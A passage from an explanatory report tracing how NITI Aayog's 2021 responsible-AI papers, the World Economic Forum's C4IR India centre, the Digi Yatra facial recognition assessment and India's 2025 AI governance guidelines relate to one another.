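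| Government-funded research | Institutions may have to adopt responsible AI structures | Researchers may have to state the likely impact |

NITI Aayog did not explain the cuts. Its warning about delays and extra layers in procurement suggests one reason, since a committee with such broad duties could slow a purchase considerably. It may also have expected the Council to restore some of the detail later through its operating procedures for expert committees. The committees were never compulsory, as the draft stated only that a purchase "may include" an ethical review. Part 1's self-assessment guide had already recommended an ethics committee, so the idea remained there in less detail.

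### Where the ideas came from

The draft's acknowledgements list only people who reviewed and commented on the slides: Mayank Vatsa of the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, Arghya Sengupta and Ameen Jauhar of the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a team at Google and John Havens of the IEEE. The draft does not mention the Forum. However, it also drew on a year of expert consultations. C4IR India facilitated the consultations on the principles during that period and could have influenced the draft through them.

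Part 2 again credits the Forum as Knowledge partner without specifying India, and Sarkar is the only Forum staff member it thanks by name. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldass gave legal input. The draft already included the Council and the review of public purchases, so the Forum's credit in August is not evidence that it proposed either.

Satish and Syal took the risk rule almost word for word from Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which they credit in an appendix. The advice to assess people and their surroundings as well as software also came from the commission. The broader idea of matching regulation to risk was already in Part 1.

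The Council's models were the United Kingdom's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Singapore's Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data, both described in the draft and the final paper. Each body advises its government and sits under a ministry or public agency. NITI Aayog had already looked to the United Kingdom for such a model in 2018.

### The Forum's toolkits in the appendix

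The Forum's visible contribution is in Appendix 1, which collects tools for evaluating and governing AI systems. Two of the tools come from the Forum, and the others are a scorecard from the government of Tamil Nadu and a set of standards and courses from the IEEE.

The first Forum tool is a toolkit for company boards. Directors supervise a company's managers but may know little about AI, so the toolkit gives them background and questions to ask on subjects such as strategy, risk and cybersecurity. Part 2 describes only the ethics module, which helps directors draw up a code of AI ethics, decide what an ethics board should do, choose its members, assess the code that the board drafts, and monitor whether the company follows it.

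C4IR India does not appear among the toolkit's makers. According to the World Economic Forum's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Toolkit Helps Companies Protect Society and Their Business* (2020), more than 100 companies and technology experts spent a year on it. The main work was done by fellows in the C4IR network, who were staff from Accenture, the bank BBVA, IBM and the drinks company Suntory. The toolkit's home page lists Ana Rollán of BBVA as project lead. The Forum also credits its San Francisco centre with the analysis of directors' responsibilities behind the toolkit. Indian companies may have been among the contributors, but the known work took place elsewhere.

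The second tool, the World Economic Forum's *Chatbots RESET* (2020), has closer links to India. It is a framework for chatbots in healthcare, with 10 principles and 75 recommended actions for developers, healthcare providers and regulators. RESET stands for "Reveal, Escalate, Substitute, Explain and Track". The actions apply at different stages, from development to wider use, and vary with the type of chatbot. A chatbot that helps decide the treatment of a serious illness needs more safeguards than one that gives general advice on a minor condition.

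The framework's two lead authors were Sarkar, a project lead for AI at the Forum, and Venkataraman Sundareswaran, a fellow from Mitsubishi Chemical, which supported the project. Executives of the Indian companies Apollo Hospitals, Tech Mahindra and Jio Platforms wrote three of the four forewords. An official of India's National Health Authority spoke at an early panel discussion, and a specialist from the Public Health Foundation of India also contributed. But the credits do not list anyone as a member of C4IR India. These Indian contributors could have joined through the centre, Sarkar or their employers' own dealings with the Forum.

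Sarkar's involvement is the most likely explanation for the framework's place in the appendix, since Part 2 thanks her and came out eight months after the framework. But NITI Aayog could also have chosen it because it suited India's growing use of digital healthcare.

There is no record of C4IR India piloting the framework. The World Economic Forum's *Chatbots RESET Framework Pilot Projects* (2021) announced a report on deployments by Forum partners three months after Part 2, but did not name the partners. The Forum's *Chatbots RESET Framework* describes a later trial with the network's centre in Rwanda. An Indian company may have run one of the earlier pilots, with or without the centre's help. The Forum's page for C4IR India mentions neither toolkit, but it mostly describes current projects and could easily omit older ones.

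### The Forum's procurement guide

Part 2 does not cite *AI Procurement in a Box*, the World Economic Forum's guide for governments that buy AI, although it is the Forum document closest to Part 2's advice on public purchasing. The Forum published the guide in June 2020, seven months before comments closed on NITI Aayog's enforcement draft. The guide grew out of a C4IR project that began in November 2018, and the Forum developed it with the British government, the consultancy Deloitte and the software company Splunk.

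The guide and Part 2 have much in common. The guide advises governments to assemble a team from several disciplines, follow relevant laws and codes of practice, and make algorithms accountable and transparent. Part 2 recommends a committee with mixed expertise, clear liability, and purchases that follow the principles. But the guide also advises buyers to start from a defined need, talk to potential suppliers, and check the quality and accessibility of their own data. Part 2's section on procurement covers none of these steps and focuses on model documents, sandboxes, and measures of trustworthiness.

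São Paulo's metro set up an independent board of specialists to assess the risks of an AI system for monitoring its tracks, according to the World Economic Forum's *Unpacking AI Procurement in a Box* (2022). The board resembles the committees in NITI Aayog's draft, but there is no sign that either side copied the other, and buyers facing the same problem can easily reach the same answer. NITI Aayog also had Indian precedents for its expert committee, which Part 2 compares to the advisory committees that the government already appoints for complex projects.

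The World Economic Forum lists India, along with the United Kingdom, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, among the countries where the guide had been piloted or otherwise used by May 2022. C4IR India would have been a natural partner, because the guide was one of the projects that centres in the network repeated most often. But the Forum does not identify the Indian agency, the centre's role or the date, so the Indian work may have begun only after NITI Aayog had finished Part 2.

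## What the centre and NITI Aayog have each done since 2021

After 2021 the two bodies mostly worked with other partners. NITI Aayog tried out its principles on facial recognition at airports, with help from a legal think tank. C4IR India focused on farming, health and small businesses, working with state governments and two other central government offices. In 2025 the electronics ministry published national guidelines for AI, based on a different set of principles.

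### Facial recognition at airports

In November 2022 NITI Aayog opened the third paper in its responsible AI series to public comment. The paper applies the seven principles to Digi Yatra, a Ministry of Civil Aviation programme that lets passengers pass airport checkpoints by showing their faces instead of their documents. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy was the knowledge partner this time, and four of its researchers are credited alongside two NITI Aayog staff.

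Anna Roy explained the choice in Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Leveraging Responsible Tech*. NITI Aayog wanted to enforce its principles in a test case and had found Vidhi's earlier work on AI ethics and facial recognition useful. Vidhi also reports there that it contributed "extensive research" to the 2021 papers, which name only the Forum as Knowledge partner, so an organisation could do substantial work for NITI Aayog without holding that title.

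Facial recognition software finds a face in an image, converts its features into numbers and compares them with stored images. In a one-to-one check, it tests whether a person matches a single stored record, as when a phone unlocks. In a one-to-many search, it looks for a match among all the stored records, which is how police forces try to identify people in a crowd. One-to-many searches are riskier because the people on camera may not know about them, the images are often poor, and a mistake can put an innocent person under suspicion.

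Digi Yatra uses one-to-one checks. A passenger enrols through an app, which keeps the travel credential on the phone. A security officer confirms the passenger's identity the first time, and cameras verify it at later checkpoints. The airport is supposed to delete the face data 24 hours after departure. Anyone who does not enrol can still show documents to an officer.

NITI Aayog was already helping to build the Digi Yatra programme when it commissioned Vidhi to assess it. In 2021 the Digi Yatra Foundation, the non-profit company set up to run the programme, asked NITI Aayog to help find a start-up to build the central system. NITI Aayog formed an expert committee and ran a competition jointly with the foundation, the government's Atal Innovation Mission and Amazon Web Services. The competition used 11,157 images of 1,000 people, many with their faces partly disguised, to train and test the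 entrants' software.

Vidhi's researchers nevertheless found serious gaps in the programme's rules:

- Operators could change the 24-hour deletion period for security reasons. The researchers wanted an ethics committee to define these exceptions and review them regularly.
- Operators could share passenger data with any security or government agency under whatever protocols applied at the time. The researchers wanted published protocols that satisfy the Supreme Court's 2017 *Puttaswamy* ruling on privacy, under which an intrusion by the state needs a legal basis, a legitimate aim and proportionate means.
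- A "head of the family" could apparently consent for a spouse or dependent parent. The researchers wanted every adult to consent separately.
- The programme provided for audits by "independent teams" without specifying who they were. The researchers asked for a definition that includes auditors from outside government.

The paper also makes recommendations for other public uses of facial recognition. Parliament should pass a data protection law that binds state agencies, including the police. Developers should publish accuracy rates for different groups of Indians and pass doubtful cases to a person. People harmed by a system should be able to complain to an ombudsman, or go to court in serious cases. Each agency should appoint an expert committee to set acceptable error rates, oversee the system and publish an annual report.

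That committee restores much of the ethical review that NITI Aayog had cut from Part 2. The recommendations leave the work to separate committees and give no role to the Council for Ethics and Technology that Part 2 had proposed.

The paper is a limited test of the principles. It compares Digi Yatra's written policy with them but reports no error rates from airports, so it can reveal missing safeguards but not whether the existing ones work. An airport is also an easy case because passengers can refuse facial recognition and use another queue. Eight of the 17 Indian systems listed in an annex are for policing or surveillance, where consent is rarely possible. Vidhi had the expertise to assess a harder case, having already studied the Delhi Police's use of the technology and the risk that it discriminates by religion.

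The paper mentions the Forum's part in the 2019 consultations but gives it no role in this study. Vidhi's researchers cited the Forum's 2021 white paper on facial recognition in police investigations for a general point about algorithms, and a press release about a paperless travel pilot between Canada and the Netherlands. The more important citation is in the advice on procurement, which draws on the Forum's 2019 guidelines for buying AI and on British government guidelines. It tells agencies to describe the problem they want to solve instead of specifying a product, and to assess the risks before inviting bids. Part 2 had left out the first of these steps. This advice thus reached NITI Aayog's series through the Forum's published work, with no sign that C4IR India was involved.

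### The edition of April 2024

NITI Aayog published the draft as its own discussion paper but issued the later edition as a research paper by Vidhi. It funded the paper but disclaimed its findings, so an official who finds the recommendations inconvenient can now point out that NITI Aayog does not endorse them.

The opening chapters changed little. They now describe Digi Yatra as an existing system instead of a proposed one, but still refer to the 2021 papers as published "last year". Two of the revisions soften the account of the risks. The draft warned that cameras can capture faces from a distance, "including through covert means", and the 2024 edition omits that phrase. The annex on rights no longer has a separate heading on threats to people who never enrolled.

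That threat is easy to overlook in a voluntary scheme. An agency might collect photographs for one purpose and then add them to a facial recognition system's gallery. The software may mistake somebody who never agreed to take part for a person in one of those photographs, and the misidentified person may have to deal with the consequences. The researchers may have moved this point elsewhere in the annex, but the new edition does not explain the change, and neither revision adds a safeguard.

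### The centre's work in farming and health

In its best-documented projects, C4IR India has worked with state governments to put technology into use. One of the earliest, Medicine from the Sky, delivered medical supplies by drone in Telangana. The World Economic Forum's *Medicine from the Sky, India* (2022) describes it as the first organised programme of its kind under India's relaxed drone rules. A later operation in the mountains of Arunachal Pradesh employed 15 young local people to fly and service the drones, according to the World Economic Forum (2024).

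The main AI project in agriculture is Saagu Baagu, which began with chilli farmers in Telangana's Khammam district. It gives farmers AI-based information about their soil and advice on fertiliser and pesticide, and uses software to test crop quality. In MIT SMR India's *What the World Economic Forum Collaboration Means for India's AI*, Purushottam Kaushik, then head of the centre, said that the project had helped over 55,000 farmers and that incomes had roughly doubled in one season, rising by nearly $800 an acre. A second phase covers five crops in ten districts.

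That would be a large increase, but Kaushik gave no comparison with similar farmers outside the project. Chilli prices and the weather can change a farmer's income a lot from year to year, so the figure does not show how much of the gain came from AI.

In Meghalaya, community health workers use AI tools to identify possible cancer cases early. Kaushik said patients were getting into care sooner but gave no numbers. The important figures for a screening tool would be how many cancers it misses and how many healthy people it sends for further tests. Part 1's self-assessment guide had called for such error rates.

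The Forum's Telangana affiliate, set up in 2023, also works on healthcare and the life sciences.

### The claim of 1.25 million people

In January 2025 the Forum published a report on the centre's first six years. Its summary, the World Economic Forum's *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR) India* (2025), puts the number of citizens "directly impacted" at 1.25 million. Jeremy Jurgens, a managing director of the Forum, went further, saying the centre had "improved the lives" of that many people, according to a report by the news agency PTI in OrissaPOST's *India at forefront of age defined by tech evolution* (2025). The centre's next goal is 10 million.

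The summary does not explain how the Forum counted. The 55,000 chilli farmers would make up less than 5% of the total, or less than a quarter if each were counted with four relatives. Most of the total must therefore come from other projects, later phases of this one, or a broad definition of impact. For example, the Forum might have counted everyone who lives near a clinic that receives drone deliveries. Even if the number is a fair estimate of how many people a project could serve, it is weak evidence of how many are better off.

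In an earlier version of the World Economic Forum's page for C4IR India, Akash Ambani, chairman of the telecoms company Reliance Jio, called Reliance "a founding partner of the centre" and said the centre had engaged nearly 200 institutions. He did not specify what Reliance had contributed. The centre is in Reliance's corporate park, and the company may have provided premises, money or both.

### AI for India 2030

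The centre's main national AI programme since 2021 is AI for India 2030, which began in January 2024. It brings companies, universities, civil society and government together to spread the use of AI in particular industries. Its hosts are the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, the software industry association Nasscom and C4IR India (World Economic Forum, 2025).

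The programme has produced two "playbooks", or practical guides, one on farming and one on small businesses. The title page of the second, the World Economic Forum's *Transforming Small Businesses* (2025), also names BCG X, the technology arm of the Boston Consulting Group. The World Economic Forum's white paper *Shaping the AI Sandbox Ecosystem for the Intelligent Age* followed in October 2025. It describes a framework, with strategic and operational parts, for people who plan and run sandboxes, or supervised trials.

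| AI project | Government partner |
|---|---|
| Saagu Baagu, advice for farmers | Telangana |
| Early cancer detection | Meghalaya |
| AI for India 2030 | Electronics ministry and Principal Scientific Adviser |
| Playbooks and sandbox paper, 2025 | Electronics ministry and Principal Scientific Adviser |

Business Today's *World Economic Forum launches AI Playbook, Sandbox White Paper* (2025) lists the same two government partners for the October launch. None of these accounts names NITI Aayog as a partner. It may have helped as coordinator without receiving credit, especially by introducing the centre to ministries, but the electronics ministry, not NITI Aayog, spoke publicly for the partnership. When the Forum released its report in January 2025, the ministry's secretary, S. Krishnan, said the ministry's work with the centre focused on health, education, smart cities and agriculture. Those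 are four of the five sectors NITI Aayog had chosen in 2018.

### The governance guidelines of November 2025

The electronics ministry also took the lead on AI rules. In July 2025 it appointed a committee to draft a national framework, which became the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The committee concluded that India does not need a separate AI law for now, because existing laws cover many of the risks, but it wanted a review to find the gaps. For example, it wanted to check whether India's ban on tests that reveal the sex of a foetus for selective abortion covers AI models that analyse medical scans.

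The committee adapted the guidelines' seven principles, called sutras, from an August 2025 report on AI in finance by a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, rather than from NITI Aayog's seven principles. The sutras are trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandable by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability.

Both lists include safety, fairness, accountability and transparency, as do most statements of AI ethics. NITI Aayog also included a privacy principle, while the committee left privacy mainly to the data protection law that Parliament passed in 2023. NITI Aayog based its list on the Constitution, whereas the sutras come from a financial regulator's advisers. One sutra has no equivalent in the 2021 list: when other considerations are equal, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary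 restraint".

That sutra matters most when the evidence is uncertain. Under Part 2, a regulator would begin with a sandbox or a limited release for an AI system whose risks are unclear. The committee also recommended sandboxes, but a company could cite the sutra to argue for a wider release while the trial continues. The regulator could reply that the sutra applies only when other considerations are equal, which they are not if there is a credible danger to patients or passengers.

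The committee considered risks that Part 1 left out because it covered only narrow AI. It discussed AI agents that act with little supervision, and included loss of control among its six categories of risk. Its main safeguard is human approval for critical decisions. Where software acts too fast for people to intervene, as in automated share trading, the committee suggested automatic limits and circuit breakers.

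The committee also proposed a national database of AI incidents, to which organisations could report harm without the threat of a penalty. This proposal comes closer than any of NITI Aayog's papers to the aviation model praised in the 2018 strategy. However, a database that relies on voluntary reports would probably miss many failures, and the committee did not propose an independent investigator.

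The main chapters of the guidelines do not name the 2021 papers or the Forum as a source for the sutras. The central bank's committee could have drawn on NITI Aayog's work, which would make the influence indirect. The preface attributes the vision of "AI for All" to Prime Minister Modi, although NITI Aayog had used the phrase as the theme of its 2018 strategy.

C4IR India had closer links to the officials responsible for the guidelines. Ajay Kumar Sood, the Principal Scientific Adviser, wrote the preface, and Krishnan wrote the foreword. Their offices were the centre's government partners in AI for India 2030. The sandbox paper came out only weeks before the guidelines, but that timing is not evidence that the centre influenced the text. The committee had been at work since July, and NITI Aayog had recommended sandboxes four years earlier.

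### The Council and the other proposals of 2021

There is no sign that the government ever created the Council for Ethics and Technology. The clearest evidence is *India AI Governance Guidelines*, dated 15 February 2026, from the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office. It lists only two existing institutions for AI governance, the electronics ministry and NITI Aayog. The government could have created the Council under another name, but the 2025 committee proposed new bodies to do much of the Council's work.

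The AI Governance Group would be a small, permanent body of government agencies that coordinates policy across ministries and regulators. The Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise it, and the existing AI Safety Institute would supply research and testing. NITI Aayog would be one of the advisory bodies, alongside the Principal Scientific Adviser's office.

The new design corrects one weakness of the Council, which could only advise. The committee wanted the Governance Group to make decisions and issue guidelines, while regulators continued to enforce the law in their own sectors. But the Council would have had members from civil society, industry and the humanities. Because the Group is made up of government agencies, it is less exposed to pressure from companies and also further from the people AI affects. The expert committee could make up for that distance if its members come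 from a wide enough range of backgrounds.

PIB's summary still listed both new bodies among the committee's recommendations, and gave their creation as a short-term task. The other proposals from Part 2 had advanced unevenly by then:

| Proposal in 2021 | Position in 2025–26 |
|---|---|
| A list of high-risk uses | The committee recommended that India develop a system for classifying risk |
| Sandboxes | Recommended again, with pilots as a medium-term task |
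| More detailed public data | AIKosh, a government platform, grew from 1,500 datasets in August 2025 to over 9,500 by February 2026 |
| Ethical conditions in public purchasing | The committee recommended training officials to manage purchases |

The first row has the most serious consequences because NITI Aayog's whole scheme depended on sorting AI systems by risk, and more than four years later India still had no agreed way to do it. The growth of AIKosh is progress on access to data, but the number of datasets does not show whether they represent disadvantaged groups well enough to test a model for bias. In 2025 the committee was still asking for standard datasets for that purpose.

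### The partnership in 2026

The World Economic Forum's current page for C4IR India, updated in 2026, still describes the centre as a collaboration that NITI Aayog coordinates, but does not explain what that coordination now involves. It lists six areas of work: agriculture, the space economy, advanced air mobility, AI for India 2030, healthcare and advanced energy. The only central government partner it names for a particular project is the aviation ministry, for the work on new kinds of aircraft.

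Kaushik, whom the World Economic Forum's earlier page listed as the centre's head, is no longer on the staff list, and nobody on it now has that title. The page no longer lists the Telangana affiliate, but it may still be open, since Jha counted it as a member of the network in January 2026. The only affiliate now listed is the one in Andhra Pradesh, which will work on energy and cyber resilience.
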